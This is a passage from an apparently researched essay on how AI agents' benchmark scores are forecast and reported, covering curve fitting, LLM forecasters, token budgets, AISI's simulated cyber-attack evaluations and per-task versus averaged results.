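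A more direct check would use the results of individual hidden tests. If solving some units makes others easier to solve, a run that has solved more units by hour three should make its next gain sooner than another run of the same agent on the same task. The comparison would have to account for the leading run having fewer units left, and for the possibility that it made a better early decision.

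### Forecasts of the average

A formula can be useful for prediction even if the explanation for it is wrong. To test the log-sigmoid's predictions, ByteDance fitted it to the first 6.5 hours of each agent's average and compared the extended curve with the remaining 5.5 hours. *EdgeBench* reports a typical error below one point for all five agents.

That is accurate, but these averages are easy to forecast. A straight line on a logarithmic time axis, drawn through just the averages at hours four and six, also comes close to the result at hour twelve:

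| Agent | Hour 4 | Hour 6 | Straight-line forecast for hour 12 | Actual score at hour 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 52.2 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 48.6 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 40.8 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 37.2 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.1 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 31.0 |

The straight line misses by 0.2 to 1.5 points, while a forecast of no further gain after hour six would miss by 2.0 to 4.5. The averages therefore contain a real trend, but a short forecast doesn't require the theory. The log-sigmoid should have a larger advantage over longer periods, because a straight line never flattens. Both forecasts cover the same runs and tasks that supplied the early scores, so they don't show how well the curve would predict a new set of tasks.

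### Forecasts for single tasks

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, tried to forecast scores on individual tasks. For 252 task-agent pairs from the public *EdgeBench* scores, they fitted curves to the scores at hours two and four and predicted the scores at hours six to twelve.

They compared the log-sigmoid with a "retry curve" based on repeated attempts. In a simplified form, it is

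S(t) = S_max × (1 − e^(−rt))

where r is the rate at which attempts succeed. Two scores are too few to fit these curves reliably, so Liu and colleagues also used typical constants from other tasks in the same family. They left out every agent's scores on the task they were forecasting.

| Hour | Median error, retry curve | Median error, log-sigmoid | Errors below 20%, retry curve | Errors below 20%, log-sigmoid |
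|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 87% | 81% |
| 8 | 6.5% | 5.8% | 78% | 73% |
| 10 | 8.9% | 8.8% | 69% | 66% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 10.9% | 65% | 62% |

Neither curve had the lower median error at every hour. The retry curve describes attempts that never build on one another, but it predicts about as well as the curve ByteDance derives from accumulated progress. Liu and colleagues conclude that accurate predictions don't show what happens inside an agent.

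By hour twelve, more than a third of the forecasts from either curve missed by at least 20%, even though the median errors look small. The percentages leave out four combinations at each hour that still scored zero, where percentage error is undefined.

Three curves from the long runs show why the larger errors occur. The forecasts in the next table use only the scores at hours two and four, with β fixed at 1 for the log-sigmoid. Liu and colleagues' forecasts for these cases may differ because they also draw on other tasks.

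| Task and agent | Hour 2 | Hour 4 | Retry forecast for hour 12 | Log-sigmoid forecast for hour 12 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes, Opus 4.8 | 31.0 | 41.8 | 47.5 | 54.4 | 50.6 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes, GPT-5.5 | 43.7 | 48.3 | 48.8 | 51.9 | 75.1 |
| Ordering 1,000 elements, GLM-5.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 33.2 |

Both forecasts for Opus 4.8 are within 8% of the actual score. For GPT-5.5 they miss by about a third, and for GLM-5.1 by more than 90%. The early scores of GPT-5.5 were already levelling off and those of GLM-5.1 were almost flat, and a curve that continues such a slowdown cannot predict a late breakthrough.

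Even these forecasts are for scores averaged over up to three runs rather than for single runs, and averaging softens some of the jumps. Liu and colleagues also didn't compare their curves with a forecast of no change after hour four. Many scores barely move in the later hours, so that forecast might also do well on the typical task, and we can't tell how much either curve improves on it.

### Forecasts for research agents

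*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison of forecasts with a simple prediction of no change. Most of the study concerns forecasts of how models develop during training, but one part covers agents that repeatedly improve a solution, such as a machine-learning program. The forecaster is given the first 5% to 20% of a run and predicts the best-so-far score for the rest. The forecasters were three large language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) and LC-PFN, a neural network that extrapolates learning curves from the numbers alone.

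Zhao and colleagues measure the skill of a forecast against the last value, which means assuming that the best score will not change:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the last value)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one that does only as well as repeating the last value has a skill of 0. A skill of −0.5 means the error is one and a half times that of repeating the last value. The study averages the error ratios within each source of runs and then across sources. The table shows the results when forecasters saw only the curve. It leaves out Haiku 4.5, which had a skill of −0.16 over all eight sources.

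| Source | Kind of run | Test tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | LC-PFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gome | Machine-learning engineering | 11 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Autoresearch Bench | Research loops of 4 to 12 hours | 5 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Solo-vs-forum | Coding agents, 12 hours | 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| EvoTrace | Evolutionary search | 5 | −0.02 | −0.16 | 0.09 |
| OpenRSI Index | Self-improvement on machine-learning tasks | 3 | −0.33 | −0.42 | −0.21 |
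| Evo-LLM | Evolutionary search | 2 | −0.65 | −0.54 | 0.00 |
| OpenEvolve | Search for faster program kernels | 2 | −0.88 | −0.07 | −1.04 |
| AlgoTune | Agents with a one-dollar budget | 16 | −0.89 | −0.93 | −0.06 |
| All eight sources | | 47 | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

Overall, no forecaster beat the last value, but none was clearly worse either, since the 95% intervals for the totals all include zero. On AlgoTune and Evo-LLM, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 were both clearly worse, with intervals entirely below zero. On AlgoTune their errors were almost twice as large as the last value's. The Evo-LLM result deserves less weight because it rests on only two tasks. On 31 *EdgeBench* tasks, which Zhao and colleagues report separately, GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of −0.06, with an interval that includes zero.

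For the Gome runs, where the results were good, the horizontal axis is the position within the finished record. The cut at 20% therefore depends on how long the run eventually lasted, which a forecaster watching a live run wouldn't know. Without Gome, the totals fall to −0.22 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.15 for Opus 5.

GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast error rose by 27% when it also received the task description, the evaluation notes and details of the agent. Replacing a run's configuration with one from another task made no measurable difference, so the forecasters evidently gained nothing from the configuration.

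The totals also omit runs in which the best score never changes after the cut, because predicting the last value then has zero error and the skill formula would divide by zero. The language models each had between 104 and 109 such runs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted a noticeable gain in 81% of them, Opus 5 in 85% and Haiku 4.5 in 68%, compared with 25% for LC-PFN. The language models evidently predicted progress far too often. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 were also no better than chance at predicting which runs would stagnate.

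The same two models were much better at forecasting ordinary training. On language models' training losses, GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of 0.66 and Opus 5 had 0.65. On reinforcement learning rewards, which are noisier, they scored 0.35 and 0.43, respectively. A training loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, many of which the model learns at different times, so it is smooth for much the same reason as an average over many tasks. The best-so-far score of one agent on one task is not averaged in this way.

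Several runs of the same task are easier to forecast together than individually. Zhao and colleagues showed the forecasters the first 20% of every run of a task under the same setting and asked for the later median and the later best score. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 had skills of 0.33 and 0.34 on the median, about the same as a statistical baseline. Their skills on the best score were −0.07 and 0.03, no real improvement over repeating the last value. This makes sense, because one breakthrough can raise the best score but usually has little effect on the median.

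The forecasts were most useful for deciding which tasks still had room for improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking of tasks by their remaining gain had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.42 with two runs per task and 0.63 with eight. The best baseline, trained on runs from other sources, reached 0.54 with all the runs, but the study did not directly test the difference. Without any curves, the ranking no longer matched the actual one. The early runs of a task therefore contain useful information about its future, even when no single run can be extrapolated reliably.

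### Rare jumps in a forecast

A forecast can have a small typical error and still miss nearly all the progress. Suppose ten tasks each have a score of 20, and by the end of the run nine are still at 20 while one has reached 80. A forecast of no change has a median error of zero, but it misses the entire 60-point gain on the only task where continuing was worthwhile.

A single predicted score is often the wrong kind of forecast for one run. If a run is at 20 points, with a 30% chance of jumping to 80 and a 70% chance of staying at 20, its expected final score is 38, which will never occur. A prediction of 20 is right 70% of the time and has an average absolute error of 18 points, compared with about 25 for a prediction of 38. But someone deciding whether to continue the run needs to know about the 30% chance of a jump, and neither prediction includes it.

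Zhao and colleagues asked for low, middle and high forecasts, but their skill score uses only the middle one. A forecaster whose high forecast correctly allowed for a jump would get no credit for it. Testing such warnings requires many comparable runs. If a forecaster gives each of many plateaus a 30% chance of ending in a jump within four hours, about 30% of them should do so, and plateaus given a higher chance should do so more often.

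## What average scores leave out of capability evaluations

A capability evaluation measures what an AI system can do, often to help a developer or a government decide how to release it and which safeguards it needs. These decision-makers usually see an average over many tasks, which can hide large changes on individual tasks. In the harness comparison in *EdgeBench*, GPT-5.5's average over 14 tasks was almost the same in one continuous session as in the Ralph loop, but its scores on individual tasks differed by up to 24 points.

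| Task | Continuous session | Ralph loop | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a source of groundwater pollution | 38.5 | 62.2 | +23.7 |
| Advertising copy | 77.0 | 97.3 | +20.3 |
| Battery wear forecasts | 30.2 | 48.8 | +18.6 |
| Image-scaling library | 15.3 | 25.2 | +9.9 |
| Portfolio risk | 25.0 | 34.3 | +9.3 |
| Rewriting git | 18.4 | 22.0 | +3.6 |
| OpenTTD | 28.1 | 30.6 | +2.5 |
| Proofs about combinatorial games | 38.2 | 39.8 | +1.6 |
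| Reconstructing a pollution plume | 16.4 | 17.3 | +0.9 |
| Symbolic integration | 44.0 | 37.7 | −6.3 |
| Text adventure | 55.7 | 40.2 | −15.5 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes | 75.1 | 58.6 | −16.5 |
| Compiler for a new language | 72.4 | 52.6 | −19.8 |
| PocketBase | 62.5 | 41.7 | −20.8 |
| Average | 42.6 | 43.4 | +0.8 |

Nine scores rose and five fell, with an average absolute change of 12.1 points. But each score is the mean of only three runs. If single runs had a standard deviation of about 19 points, chance could produce changes of this size, and GPT-5.5's continuous runs on the Fermat task varied even more. One bad run could explain the drop on PocketBase, since two runs at 62.5 and one at zero average 41.7. The table therefore doesn't show that the loop helped or hurt on any particular task. It also doesn't show that the two harnesses are equally good, because the net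 average change of 0.8 points has a standard error of about 4 points.

*EdgeBench* also tried a goal mode, in which the agent sets itself a goal at the start and keeps it active until it has validated the work. GPT-5.4's average score rose from 26.1 to 31.8, but most of the increase came from two tasks. PocketBase and symbolic integration each gained about 33 points, while the other twelve tasks gained an average of only 1.2. The goal-mode score for symbolic integration comes from just two runs.

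### Stopping a test during a plateau

If an evaluation ends while the agent is on a plateau, it records a failure, which a reader may mistake for inability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested how often the usual limits cause this. The study, mostly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks.

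| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

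Raising the budget above its usual level improved scores a lot on the first two benchmarks and almost not at all on the other three. The size of the usual budget alone doesn't explain this difference, because HealthBench has the smallest and its scores barely improved. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

Small token budgets also hide ability on long tasks more than on short ones because, as AISI points out, longer tasks need more tokens and so are cut off first. The Decoder reports that about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks were solved only with more than 10 million tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the company Irregular, concluded that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity.

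Even a test with a large budget can declare a plateau too early. McFadyen and colleagues describe a curve as having weak remaining growth if it rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end:

growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

With 100 tasks and five runs per task, one additional success raises the average by 0.2 percentage points, which gives a growth of 0.66. An agent could solve a task for the first time just before the limit, and its average curve would still count as nearly flat.

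A larger budget doesn't help every stuck agent. When the models got no feedback, between 92% and 100% of runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended before the tokens ran out because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. To get further, the agent would have needed a different approach.

There is thus good evidence that published scores have understated what models can do, but these studies don't document a case of anyone releasing a dangerous model because of such a score. When an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems, AISI interpreted the result cautiously. It noted in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so the failure was weak evidence of how well it could handle industrial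 systems.

### Smooth trends and sudden abilities

In AISI's other simulated attack, The Last Ones, the agent has to break into a corporate network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. With up to 100 million tokens per run, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps in ten runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. This moderate improvement in the average doesn't show that Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of its ten runs, which no earlier model had done.

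The average of 22 steps also doesn't describe a typical run. Three of the ten runs completed all 32 steps, which accounts for 96 of the roughly 220 steps in total. The other seven averaged about 18, only about two more than Opus 4.6. For a company whose network is under attack, the three complete runs matter far more than those two extra steps.

Full completions are a noisy measure, though. Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, so Opus 4.6 may have been able to finish the attack occasionally. The average number of steps includes every run, even the failures, so it is better for tracking progress before the first success. A report needs both numbers and the token budget. According to AISI, no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a 10-million-token test would have shown no full completions.

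A smooth trend in an average doesn't rule out such a first success. Evaluators' trends have also underestimated later models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time an expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

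Then a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. It also finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. The difference on The Last Ones could be luck, since a split at least this uneven would occur 37% of the time if the nine successes had fallen at random among the twenty attempts. The successes on Cooling Tower are more striking because AISI found them in a new version of the same model, between major releases.

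Sudden gains in single abilities do occur, but this doesn't prove that evaluators have treated a smooth trend as reassurance. AISI explicitly warned that its trend was neither a prediction nor a fixed law. The main danger is that readers will look at the chart and miss the warning.

### Regressions after an update

An update can improve a model overall while making it worse at one task. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while it got better at questions that require combining several facts. The accuracy fell partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked, so the model may have kept some of the underlying ability. Software that relied on the old behaviour would have had the same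 problem either way.

The study found this drop because it examined the tasks separately. It doesn't show that the developer or an outside evaluator had missed the drop, and the claim that averages have hidden important regressions from evaluators is still largely hypothetical. However, evaluators could easily miss a regression on one task, because it would barely change an average over many.

Looking at every task separately creates a different problem, because chance can look like a regression. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs before an update and five of ten afterwards, a standard test shows that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 14% of the time, which isn't strong evidence of a regression. An evaluator who checks 134 unchanged tasks using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about seven of them by mistake. A sensible procedure is to use the first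 comparison only to find suspicious tasks, then run those tasks again and judge them on the new runs alone.

### One success curve for many tasks

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, plots an agent's success rate against the length of the task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues measured length by how long a skilled person needs and fitted a curve of the form

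probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time, β sets the steepness and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. The formula is the log-sigmoid turned upside down, with the length of the task in place of the time the agent has spent. The success rate at one hour and the rate at eight hours come from different tasks, so the curve doesn't follow an agent through any single task.

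The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler formula in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He found that METR's data fit an agent with a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work:

probability of success = (1/2)^(t / h)

If the half-life h is one hour, the agent succeeds on half of the one-hour tasks and a quarter of the two-hour tasks. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks under a minute. Ord suggested that each agent might have its own half-life, and that long tasks fail more often because they contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them can ruin the attempt. He left open whether the formula applies to other sets of tasks.

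The same curve can come from an agent whose results never vary. Suppose each hour of human work in a task has a 50% chance of containing an obstacle the agent can never overcome. The share of tasks without an obstacle then halves with every additional hour, as in Ord's formula, although the agent always solves some tasks and always fails the others. The difference matters if the agent can retry. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving any one-hour task, two independent tries raise that chance to 75%, but an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks still solves only that half after a hundred tries.

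Differences between tasks can also change the shape of the pooled curve. For example, an agent might have a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and four hours on the rest. It would then succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks and 13% of eight-hour tasks, whereas a single half-life calculated from the one-hour result would predict only 4% at eight hours. The agent seems to become more dependable as tasks get longer only because most of its successes on long tasks come from the kind it is better at.

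Only repeated runs of each task can show whether an agent's failures are spread across tasks or concentrated in a few. AISI's cybersecurity suite has six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, so all its failures came from the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved that one on every attempt too, so its failures depended on the token limit. We would not expect this pattern if the chance of failure per hour were constant. Six tasks are too few to show whether the pattern is common.

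McFadyen and colleagues measure what they call reach and reliability separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, and reliability is its success rate on those tasks. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis and greater reliability on five, but they solved tasks with fewer tokens on only four. An average success rate would have combined the gains in reach and reliability into one number.

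Requiring two successes in five runs excludes lucky solutions, but it can also hide a rare ability. A model that solves a task in 10% of runs has only an 8% chance of meeting that requirement. This hardly matters for a homework problem, but if the task is an attack that someone can attempt a thousand times, evaluators should report even a single success.

### Where averages work better

Averages are still much less noisy than single scores, and they are easier to forecast, as the *EdgeBench* averages showed. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model it left out. A trend based on a single task would probably be far less stable.

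Averages also make it easier to compare models from different years if the conditions stay the same. AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens for this reason, although it knows the limit understates what models can do. Without the limit, the newest models would succeed so often that AISI could not calculate their time horizons. McFadyen and colleagues prefer to compare models at matched budgets over a wide range, which is more expensive but also shows whether the ranking changes as the budget grows.

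However, an average score is a poor basis for deciding that an agent can't carry out a particular attack, or that an update is safe for a particular customer. Both decisions require results on the relevant tasks, and if there are too few runs, evaluators should run those tasks more times.

### Reporting results for each task

Much of the advice on reporting goes back to two earlier papers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) showed that researchers were ranking learning algorithms from a handful of runs, and recommended confidence intervals and charts of the whole distribution of scores. *Rethink Reporting of Evaluation Results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) argued for breaking results down by type of task and publishing the result for every test item, so that others can look for failures the average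 hides.

A fuller report of an agent's results would include a curve for each task, showing both the current score and the best score so far. Which score is used can change the results considerably. McFadyen and colleagues normally credited a run with its best answer. When they instead counted the last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

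Quantiles show how scores are distributed across tasks. In the harness comparison, the middle half of GPT-5.5's scores ranged from 25.0 to 62.5 in the continuous session and from 30.6 to 52.6 in the Ralph loop. The loop's scores were more even, which the two averages did not show. Quantiles don't show which tasks changed, so they can't replace the table. Agarwal and colleagues also recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of scores before averaging. It is less sensitive to flukes, but it would be a bad choice for measuring dangerous abilities, because the top runs it drops may be the ones that succeeded.

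Evaluators should also record the date of every change to the model, the harness or the budget, because these changes may help explain a jump on a chart. AISI, for example, stated that its later results came from a newer version of Mythos Preview. If the best result comes from many noisy attempts, the evaluator should score it again on new tests.

A report should give results for several token budgets and say how the agent could use them. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61%, counting a question as solved if any run got it right. On FrontierMath the gain was under 3 points, and three of the newer models did better with one long run. Repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each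 answer was correct, but only 9.3 when it was not. An attacker who can see whether a break-in has worked gets this kind of feedback, but a doctor with a medical question usually does not.

Evaluators already follow parts of this advice. *EdgeBench* publishes curves for all 134 tasks and the spread between three runs. For The Last Ones, AISI charts the average number of steps at every budget up to 100 million tokens, along with the lowest and highest runs, and reports the number of full completions in the text. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times in each condition, but their main curves average over whole benchmarks.

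Model developers often disclose less. McFadyen and colleagues checked about 60 sources that report scores on their benchmarks, including research papers, developers' system cards and announcements, and public leaderboards. The table shows how many left out each setting.

| Setting | Sources that omit it |
|---|---|
| Limit on the number of turns | 93% |
| Cost limit | 93% |
| Time limit | 77% |
| Token budget | 69% |
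| Number of runs per task | 56% |
| Submissions allowed per run | 46% |

A source may omit a cost limit because there was none, but every evaluation has a number of runs, and more than half of the sources didn't state it. For TerminalBench, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports five runs per task with one submission each, but no token budget. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4 give none of the six settings for that benchmark. The developers may have tested carefully, but a reader who sees a low score in such a document can't tell whether the model was unable to solve the tasks or ran out of tokens.
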